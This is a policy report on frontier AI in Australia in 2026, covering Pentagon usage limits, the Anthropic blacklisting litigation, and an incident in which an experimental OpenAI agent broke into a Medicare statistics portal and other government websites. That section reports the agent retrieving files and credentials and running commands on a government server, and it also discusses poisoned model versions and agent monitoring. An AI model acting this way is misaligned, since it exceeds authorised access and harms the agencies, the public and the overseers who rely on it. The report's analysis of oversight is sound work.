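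Such a scheme could have helped in June if it had exempted member governments from export controls, but no published terms have turned up to show whether it would. It would help less with warnings like the one in December unless members also agreed to share what developers tell them. Britain and Canada are both in the G7, but Britain credited its intelligence partnership for the news and Canada did not say how it had learned. Australia is not in the G7, so it would have to persuade the members to admit it to the scheme or, as Merchant proposes, negotiate the same terms with Washington alone.

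## Limits on military and surveillance use

An agency may use a frontier model only in ways that its country's law, its contract and the developer's policies allow. In 2026 the US Department of Defense blacklisted Anthropic after the company insisted on two limits of its own. Australia was not involved in the dispute, but its agencies depend on the same companies, and American agencies can use the same models to analyse intelligence about foreigners, including Australians.

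### OpenAI's restrictions

OpenAI agreed at the end of February to supply the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

The published contract wording is looser. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". One sentence bars the department from using the system to run autonomous weapons without a person in control, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control, and the department writes its own policy.

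OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen its limits. The published extract gives this some support for weapons, because it cites the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy by date. But it cites the surveillance laws only by name and year of enactment, so outsiders have only OpenAI's assurance that later amendments would make no difference.

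OpenAI also relies on how it delivers the model to limit its use. The model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the safety filters, and its security-cleared staff work with the department. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which this contract does not provide. That is a good argument about a drone that has lost its data link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a connected drone.

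On 8 July, OpenAI published its National Security Principles, which an accompanying statement says apply to all of its current and future national security and law enforcement partnerships. The company will not support mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, or high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, made "without appropriate human judgment and accountability".

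The Principles are more permissive about weapons than the February red line suggests. They allow offensive operations and do not rule out targeting, although they require extra scrutiny for systems that automate much of it. Human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People need only make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration. A weapon that spends two hours searching a defined area for enemy radars, which many people would call autonomous, could pass that test without anyone approving each strike. OpenAI says the February restrictions are consistent with the Principles, which suggests it reads the red line more narrowly than an ordinary reader would.

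OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up a kind of "case law". It promises to share these precedents within the company, but not to publish them. An Australian official could therefore know the Principles well without knowing how OpenAI applies them.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

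The company prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. For the surveillance prohibition, it argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude on its systems or block a forbidden use, so it relied on the department to keep its word. OpenAI reasonably argues that its own arrangement, in which it runs the filters, offers more protection than a usage policy alone.

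### The demand, the refusal and the designation

In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording to be included in every AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Together, the threats imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

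The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the supporting risk assessment, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said "we are very close here".

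OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that, according to a State Department official, Anthropic had been offered the same compromise and rejected it. If so, the companies' main limits were similar, but they disagreed about what should define them. OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general rule and tied its exceptions to existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted its two exceptions to apply even to uses the law allowed.

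### Is a supplier that can alter its model a security risk?

In a four-page memorandum, Michael set out the government's security argument that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that new data could degrade the model, and that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile company.

He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

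Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a finished model after handing it to the department or a prime contractor. The model does not change by itself. A new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before they use it. The government did not rebut this evidence. By the summer it was arguing instead that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had "poisoned".

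This second argument is better, but it applies to every developer. Models can behave well in tests and badly later, and a military that wants current technology has to keep accepting new versions. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon also agreed to let OpenAI run and update safety filters while the department is using the model, which gives OpenAI a more direct way to interfere with a live operation than Anthropic had. A supplier's ability to alter its model therefore does not explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and signed with OpenAI.

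The remaining difference was trust. A government may reasonably prefer a supplier that does not question its operations, and it can buy from someone else. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help move its products out of the department's systems. At the appeal hearing in May, the company's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy the model (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

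### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) identifies the laws as section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. The first defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The second, part of a 2018 procurement law, defines it more broadly.

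On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had acted without first giving it a hearing. She also found that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert acts, not at open positions on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

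In early September the government told the appeals court in Washington that the second designation was a distinct action from the first, under a different statute, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the court agreed, by two votes to one, and upheld the second designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

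The majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic presented evidence that it had no remote switch, but the judges replied that it shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy on AI safety.

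Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and subversion and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In her view, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, an industry body, agreed that the effects would spread. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

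On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in effect unless a court intervenes.

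The government continued to deal with Anthropic after the designation. According to press reports in the California record, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April. The dispute was over who sets the terms of use, and the Pentagon has so far not accepted Anthropic's position.

### Does any known term protect Australians?

Two days after announcing its Pentagon contract, OpenAI added a clause prohibiting "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including through data bought from brokers. In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" generally covers citizens and permanent residents. The clause would probably protect an Australian living in Texas with a green card, but would not protect one living in Sydney. Anthropic's restriction was no wider, since it protected "Americans".

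Under another clause, which might help a little, intelligence work involving private information must comply with directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". That should exclude aimless monitoring of foreigners, but a purpose such as tracking foreign political developments could cover a great many Australians. Only the department and OpenAI could enforce the clause, and an Australian would be unlikely to learn of a breach.

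OpenAI also says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, cannot use its services under this agreement. This probably matters more to Australians than the wording on U.S. persons, because the NSA collects foreign communications on a large scale. However, the NSA could still gain access by signing its own contract, and nothing published would require that contract to protect foreigners.

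The July Principles define domestic mass surveillance as surveillance by a government "of its own population or other people within its jurisdiction". Under this definition, OpenAI would refuse to help an Australian agency spy on Australians en masse, but it would not object on the same grounds to an American agency doing so from the United States, because that surveillance would be foreign. The company's commercial standards also refer specifically to domestic surveillance. In a June statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) said the standards aim to prevent "mass domestic surveillance".

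OpenAI has had a cyber partnership with Australia since June, so the Principles should already apply to at least one Australian agency. However, they are company policy, and OpenAI expects to revise them. Neither OpenAI nor Australia has published an Australian contract that repeats them. Anthropic's memorandum with Australia does not address military use. The Pentagon had negotiated looser terms than ordinary commercial customers get, so an Australian agency on commercial terms might face tighter limits than American forces did, perhaps without requesting them.

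The only known company term that protects Australians in Australia from American use of these models is the general requirement of a foreign intelligence purpose. One published policy restricts Australian agencies, and the company can change it.

The Pentagon's ban on Claude could affect Australian defence firms more directly. The Pentagon told its offices to write the ban into current and future contracts, so an Australian company that supplies the US military may have to avoid using Claude for that work. It can still use Claude for other customers, given the US government's concession in California.

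### The limits in Australian law

If an Australian contract allowed "all lawful uses", Australian law would largely determine which uses were permitted. That law is fairly strict about intelligence on Australians and much looser about weapons, and most of it predates frontier AI.

The Intelligence Services Act 2001 governs ASD, the foreign intelligence service ASIS and the agency that analyses satellite imagery. These agencies need a minister's authorisation before they set out to produce intelligence on an Australian citizen or permanent resident. The minister must be satisfied that the work is necessary and its consequences reasonable, and that the person is probably involved in an activity listed in the Act, such as acting for a foreign power, endangering someone's safety or threatening security. For threats to security, the Attorney-General must normally agree as well. An authorisation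 generally lasts no more than six months. Ministers must make privacy rules on how the agencies keep and share intelligence about Australians, and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security checks compliance.

The Act regulates the purpose of an activity, so it should apply whether an analyst uses paper files or Claude. An ASD officer who asks a model for a profile of a Brisbane resident almost certainly needs an authorisation. The Act is harder to apply when a model searches a large store of foreign communications for suspicious patterns and returns the names of forty Australians, because no one set out to produce intelligence on them. The privacy rules would govern what happens to the names, but the minister might never have considered those people. Anthropic feared something similar would happen to Americans.

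ASD's intelligence work concerns people and organisations outside Australia. Inside the country, the security service ASIO and the police generally need a warrant to intercept calls and messages, and interception without legal authority is a crime. These rules forbid mass surveillance through unauthorised interception, but they do less to restrict the analysis of data that an agency already holds lawfully or can buy. The Privacy Act also largely exempts the intelligence agencies.

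Australia is a party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and the United States is not. Article 36 of the protocol requires Australia to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The Department of Defence carries out these reviews itself and does not normally publish them. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target would fail the review, but one that selects its own targets could pass if Defence concluded that it could distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough in the conditions planned for its use. Australian criminal law also makes it a war crime to attack civilians deliberately, with or without AI.

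Language models do not fit easily into Defence's procedure for reviewing means of warfare. A model that ranks possible targets for an officer may count as a means of warfare or as office software, and Defence may never review a model it treats as software. A review of one version is also only a limited guide to the version that replaces it six months later.

Policy adds guidance but few prohibitions. The Commonwealth's general policy on responsible use of AI exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, so Defence sets its own rules. In 2021 it published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which sets out a way to assess a project by considering who is responsible for the system, who controls it, whether people can trust it, whether its use is lawful and whether it leaves a record. The document does not ban any use. Australia has also endorsed the non-binding, American-led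 political declaration on military AI, which calls for legal reviews and a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

| Use | Australian law and policy | Published company position |
|---|---|---|
| ASD deliberately produces intelligence on an Australian without authorisation | Forbids | OpenAI will not support it |
| ASD does so with a minister's authorisation | Regulates | OpenAI's Principles can allow it |
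| Police or ASIO intercept calls without a warrant or other authority | Forbids | OpenAI will not support it |
| An agency uses AI to search data it already holds lawfully | Regulates | OpenAI refuses "unconstrained" domestic monitoring |
| Forces use a weapon that nobody can direct at a military target | Forbids | OpenAI refuses to facilitate war crimes |
| Forces use a weapon that selects targets within limits set by people | Regulates, through legal review | OpenAI may allow it; Anthropic refused it to the Pentagon |
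| ASD carries out cyber operations against targets abroad | Regulates | OpenAI may allow it; Anthropic allowed it to the Pentagon |

Australian law gives Australians more protection from their own agencies than any developer's policy does, because it applies to every supplier and an independent inspector can examine the records. Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons went further than anything in Australian law.

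### Who should decide

Hegseth thought suppliers should not be able to veto military operations. Thayer (2026) makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system leaves commanders unsure whether the system will work. Voters cannot remove Amodei the way they can remove a government. Many Australians would presumably accept this argument if an American executive tried to tell the Australian navy how to defend a ship.

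Limiting use to what is lawful is a weak safeguard when the law is old and the use is secret. Anthropic argued that cheap analysis turns scattered, legally obtained records into something like a file on everybody, and legislators never voted on that. An elected government that benefits from this gap in the law has little reason to close it.

Developers know how their models fail, and they can set limits by contract long before a parliament passes a law. But the events of 2026 show how fragile those limits are. Anthropic could not detect a breach of its terms, and when it held to them it lost the customer to a competitor within hours. If the appeals ruling stands, the next developer will also have to consider the risk of a designation before refusing anything. Australia would be unwise to count on limits that American companies may not be able to maintain at home. A foreign company's veto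 over Australian operations would also be awkward for Defence, which already worries that someone overseas could switch off its tools.

OpenAI says that the democratic process should answer many of these questions, and it supports American legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, the company offers to help oversight bodies keep up with agencies that use AI. Australia's Inspector-General could use that help, though it would be uncomfortable for an inspector to learn how to examine a product mainly from the company that sells it.

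Anthropic's two reasons for its limits call for different responses. Whether a model is reliable enough to select targets is largely a technical question, and a developer that believes its product will kill the wrong people should be free to refuse the sale. Defence should want to hear that warning before it buys. Parliament should decide how much an agency may learn about the public, because that is a question about rights and the answer should be the same whichever company supplies the software.

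Parliament could, for example, require an agency to get authorisation before it uses AI to search data it already holds for information about Australians, or before it keeps the results. It could also require Defence to report each year how many AI systems did and did not go through weapons review, without naming them. The duties Albanese proposed in November would do neither, because as described they apply to developers, not to the agencies that use their models.

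An Australian statute could not stop an American agency from using a model on Australians' data held in the United States. Preventing this would require a commitment from the US government, or a developer's agreement to include a contract clause protecting foreigners. Australia could ask OpenAI to extend its wording on "U.S. persons or nationals" to citizens of allied countries, but the Pentagon would also have to agree, and it would be giving up intelligence it can now lawfully collect.

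## The OpenAI agent that entered a Medicare statistics portal

Use restrictions limit what a developer's customers do with a model, but not what the developer's own agents do during training and testing. In June 2026 one of those agents, an experimental OpenAI model, broke into a Medicare data portal run by Services Australia. Australian officials did not know about it until OpenAI emailed them in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes it as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

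### What the agent did and what it took

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released on 23 November at a senator's request. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. Most reports give the date as 18 June, the date in California at the time.

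OpenAI has given two accounts of what the agent accessed. In its September email to Services Australia, OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. In its public apology almost three weeks later, OpenAI said the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics", but that it still had no evidence of access to medical records.

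The difference over credentials matters because an agency that has lost passwords or keys needs to replace them at once and check whether anyone has used them to log in. The only written notice known to have reached Services Australia in those weeks was wrong about the credentials. OpenAI may have corrected the mistake privately before it apologised, and the credentials may not have given access to anything important.

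The harm appears to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported in November that the information taken had since become public and that it was unclear whether the intrusion broke any Australian law. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Still, the agent could run commands and write files on a government server, and someone with worse intentions could have used that access to do much more harm.

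OpenAI named four agencies whose websites its models had accessed: Services Australia, the Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A week later, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the models had accessed "at least five" federal and state websites. Both counts could be right, since one agency can run several sites. OpenAI said the activity outside the Medicare portal did not reach sensitive records.

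The activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet OpenAI's criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". That is hard to reconcile with the tabled documents, according to which the agent had tried to get the institute's non-public data. A failed attempt can look like ordinary traffic, so OpenAI's reading may have been honest. But the institute holds sensitive health data and would presumably want to know about such an attempt. A company that sets its own disclosure threshold can leave near misses like this one undisclosed.

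### Twenty-nine days before OpenAI wrote

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion when it happened. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later.

OpenAI says it wanted to investigate first and then give the government a full account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated this to Parliament in October, but conceded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". A few days of checking would have been reasonable, especially since the company was sorting through a huge number of runs and did not want to raise false alarms. Four weeks is much harder to defend, because the email that followed was only five paragraphs long and contained the mistaken reassurance about credentials.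 Services Australia also had evidence that OpenAI lacked, including whatever its own server had recorded, so the two organisations could have worked out what happened faster together.

No public rule specified when OpenAI had to disclose the incident. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 5 September, five days before the email, OpenAI was still promising a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents (cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions). It had just confirmed a separate incident involving a German wiki. Constantin notes that the European code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event. Australia had no such deadline either.

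OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address where members of the public can report security flaws. It described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. That address is right for a researcher who has noticed a flaw in a website, but OpenAI was reporting that its own model had used a flaw to get in, which calls for a phone call to someone senior. The choice of address and wording probably slowed the response, because staff who read that kind of inbox are used to checking whether a reported flaw is real.

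### Nine days inside the government

Services Australia's security team checked the inbox once a day. The team missed the email on the 10th and opened it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday the 11th, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, staff began testing for the flaw and working on repairs. They confirmed the flaw on Tuesday the 15th with help from the agency's penetration testers.

The agency told ASD the same day but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready to.

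| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells ASD | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the Coordinator and the Safety Institute know | 92 |
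| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The incident is public and the government releases terms for a review | 97 |

The technical staff checked the bug report and fixed the problem, which is roughly what good practice requires. The weakest part of the government's record is that twelve days passed before anyone took up OpenAI's offer of a briefing. Even before staff confirmed the flaw, anyone who read OpenAI's email could see that an American company was admitting to unauthorised access.

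ASD's Abigail Bradshaw told Parliament on 18 September that her agency learned about escapes by AI agents largely from the media and voluntary conversations. By then, ASD had known about the Medicare incident for three days, and only because OpenAI had chosen to write to somebody else. The Prime Minister's office apparently heard about the incident the day after she testified.

Kwon agreed at the October hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. This makes a strong case for requiring developers to report such breaches, since the only alert came from OpenAI. It also reflects badly on the portal's security. A criminal would not have reported the intrusion, and the portal's owners did not notice for twelve weeks that an outsider had run commands on a government server.

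### Why existing contacts produced no warning

OpenAI's partnership with Australia under Trusted Access for Cyber began in the same month as the intrusion. South Australia signed its memorandum with the company in August, the month in which the security team documented the incident. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles later said that Altman had not mentioned the intrusion, though Altman may not have known about it.

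No published document from the cyber partnership names a contact for incidents, specifies which incidents to report or sets a deadline for reporting them. Unpublished terms may cover these points, but the behaviour of both sides suggests that they don't. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox and the agency waited until 22 September to ask questions, which they probably would not have done if they had an agreed contact. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned to go through "all the right channels", so that several parts of a government would know what was happening.

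The people who arranged the partnership were giving defenders access to a strong model. In June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, they had little reason to think of the supplier as a possible intruder, which makes the gap easier to understand. Anthropic's memorandum has the same gap.

A named contact would have helped less than people might assume from the public argument about the inbox. It might have saved most of the nine days in September, but not the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the intrusion and did not write. Only a deadline could have shortened that period. A 72-hour limit starting on 12 August, for example, would have informed Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days sooner. The remaining 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the intrusion, and only closer monitoring of its own agents would have reduced them.

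### The apology and the October hearing

*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had relied on a public inbox. OpenAI apologised on 28 September US time (29 September in Australia). It acknowledged that its models had accessed the sites without authority and that it had handled its response badly. It also wrote that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept agencies informed as it learned more.

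Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing of the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 6 October. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon agreed that the response had not been good enough. He described the breach itself as "not super-sophisticated". An easy break-in is worse for Services Australia than a sophisticated one because many more people could repeat it, though Kwon may have meant the remark to reassure. He also suggested, rightly, that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites, but committee members might have preferred to hear this from someone outside OpenAI.

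Kwon said OpenAI had found no further cases involving Australian websites but was still looking. Information Age reported that the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide.

At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company knew of no unauthorised interaction between its models and Australian government systems. "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked," he said.

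Anthropic's record gives this some weight. In July it had disclosed that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, so it had searched before and published an embarrassing result. But a company can find only the incidents that appear in its records and that its staff decide to count, and OpenAI's treatment of the Institute of Health and Welfare shows how much that decision can matter. Orr's answer also covered only government systems, not Australian hospitals, universities or businesses, and the committee could not check the search for itself.

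### What OpenAI promised and what it has delivered

OpenAI made several commitments in the apology. Some concern its own laboratory and others are for Australia's benefit.

| Commitment | Publicly known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Appear before the parliamentary committee | Kwon testified on 6 October |
| Block live internet access in the research environments concerned, and serve stored copies of web pages | OpenAI reports that it has done this |
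| Monitor agents well enough to detect similar activity and alert staff urgently | OpenAI reports that its current systems would have caught the Australian case |
| Give dedicated support to the affected agencies | No public account found |
| Fund stronger cyber defences for Australian government and industry | No Australian amount found |
| Set up an Australian taskforce to recommend improvements | Set up in September, but no published recommendations found |

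The changes in the laboratory probably do most to prevent a repeat, because an agent that can read only stored copies of web pages cannot send commands to a live server. But OpenAI's agents now practise on a less realistic version of the internet, so the company will be under some pressure to loosen the rule later, and Australia would have no way of knowing if it did.

OpenAI will pay for the Australian work from the US$1 billion global fund it had announced on 3 September, a week before it told Services Australia about the intrusion and about three weeks after its security team had documented the intrusion. Some of the fund pays for access to OpenAI's own cyber models, so part of what Australia receives will probably be OpenAI's products, though Australian defenders may still find them useful. The apology added a promise that some of the fund would reach Australia, but without a figure nobody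 can tell whether OpenAI has kept that promise.

The taskforce is to develop recommendations "drawing on lessons from these incidents". *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a local body on AI cyber risk. Because OpenAI set it up, OpenAI presumably chooses its members and decides which lessons it examines. The taskforce could still quickly help Australia and OpenAI agree on whom OpenAI should call, about what and how soon. They could settle this in a two-page letter, without waiting for legislation.

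### The Rapid Review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the government's own inquiry, the Rapid Review. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, the review was to determine whether existing laws, governance and information sharing were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. The department had to make recommendations on reporting requirements, coordination inside government, the obligations of AI firms, the adequacy of offences and penalties, and the security of government networks. The terms also linked the review to Australia's effort to agree common standards with other countries for reporting safety incidents.

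Services Australia, ASD, the Coordinator and the Safety Institute all took part in the Review. They knew the facts, and a seven-week inquiry could hardly have worked without their help, but their involvement meant that agencies were helping to judge their own response. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and published only those. The department has since published the report.

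The reviewers found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but called its engagement since then constructive. They wrote that Australia "should demand major improvements in incident reporting from AI companies". They expected more incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic had since revealed comparable ones in other countries.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet attributed the slow policy response to procedures built for malicious attacks and to doubts about whether the incident was new. The timeline partly supports this, since ASD knew on 15 September and the Coordinator apparently did not until the 19th. The stronger information sharing that the reviewers recommended would address that four-day gap. Doubts about whether the incident was new are a poorer explanation for the time the email sat unread or the delay in asking OpenAI for details.

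The reviewers argued that AI will also change the likelihood and severity of crises outside cyber security, so every agency that leads the response to a hazard should reassess its plans. For the government's own networks, they advised replacing old technology, exposing fewer systems to the internet where possible and moving data into secure central environments. Given Kwon's description of the break-in, these measures may do more to protect similar portals than any measure specific to AI.

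The recommendations cover cooperation with developers, incentives for safe development, crisis planning and the government's own defences. Recommendations 3 and 4 concern mandatory reporting and protections for those who report, and recommendation 8 is that officials consider new criminal offences. None of the recommendations has legal force. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no reporting rule and set no start date. They are mostly worded as advice to "consider" or "explore" measures, so accepting them does not commit the government to adopting those measures.

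#### Recommendation 1: exchanging information and staff

Recommendation 1 is for the government to strengthen how it engages and exchanges information with frontier developers, including through international initiatives, expert forums, technical collaboration and personnel exchanges. Its two listed actions are to engage with OpenAI's Australian Taskforce and similar initiatives, and to explore secondments, personnel exchanges and technical placements with developers.

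An Australian official working in OpenAI's security team in August might have made a difference. They would have known that a public inbox was the wrong way to notify a government, and could have told colleagues whom to ring. However, OpenAI would probably have required its secondees to keep its secrets, so the official would have needed permission to contact the Australian government. The official would have helped only if OpenAI wanted to report properly but didn't know how, which is partly what Kwon described.

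Exchanges in the other direction, with companies lending staff to the government, would help officials interpret the records of an agent's actions, a skill few of them have had reason to learn. They would also raise problems with security clearances, and conflicts of interest because the government is proposing to regulate those companies. Sending one or two of its best evaluators to San Francisco would be a real sacrifice for the Safety Institute, which has a small budget, especially if the host then offered them jobs.

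The international part of the recommendation looks valuable. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website. If governments promptly told each other about such cases, Australia could learn that a particular kind of agent was misbehaving in another country and search its own systems before the developer had finished investigating.

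#### Recommendation 2: more of the companies' work in Australia

Recommendation 2 is that, to maximise its leverage, the government "continue to encourage" developers to establish research, training and safety-related activities in Australia. The government was already doing this. Whether building models in Australia is worth the cost is a separate question from whether it would have brought an earlier warning.

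The events of 2026 only modestly support the leverage argument. In August, OpenAI had the information, but nobody in Canberra knew there was anything to demand, so the government could not have used any leverage. Commercial ties did not prompt OpenAI to call either, as South Australia's memorandum shows. Once the incident was public, the government got an apology within days, and a senior executive appeared at a hearing in Sydney within two weeks, even though no frontier models were being trained in the country. Publicity and OpenAI's wish to keep doing business in Australia seem to have been enough.

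Local safety staff would probably help more than local data centres in a case like this. A team in Australia responsible for incidents would know which official to call, and Australian authorities could question its members without anyone having to fly in. OpenAI could hire a few such people without building a data centre.

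## Hosting and training frontier models in Australia

On Friday 18 September 2026, Australian officials told the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Canberra that the country needed frontier AI located in Australia. Parliament had set up the committee on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). Some of the officials' evidence was about running finished models in Australia, and some was about having companies train new ones there. Australia could have either without the other, and they solve different problems.

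### What ASD and Defence asked for

Abigail Bradshaw, ASD's director-general, said her agency's access to the best models was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". She wanted models hosted in Australia for extra resilience. She also supported training models there, which she said would bring "significant benefits for national security", Information Age reported.

Hosting a model in Australia protects access to it if a ship damages an undersea cable or an American data centre breaks down. ASD could also lose access if the developer suspends its account or the US government orders the developer to stop providing it, as happened in June. In those cases, whether local hosting helps depends on who operates the computers.

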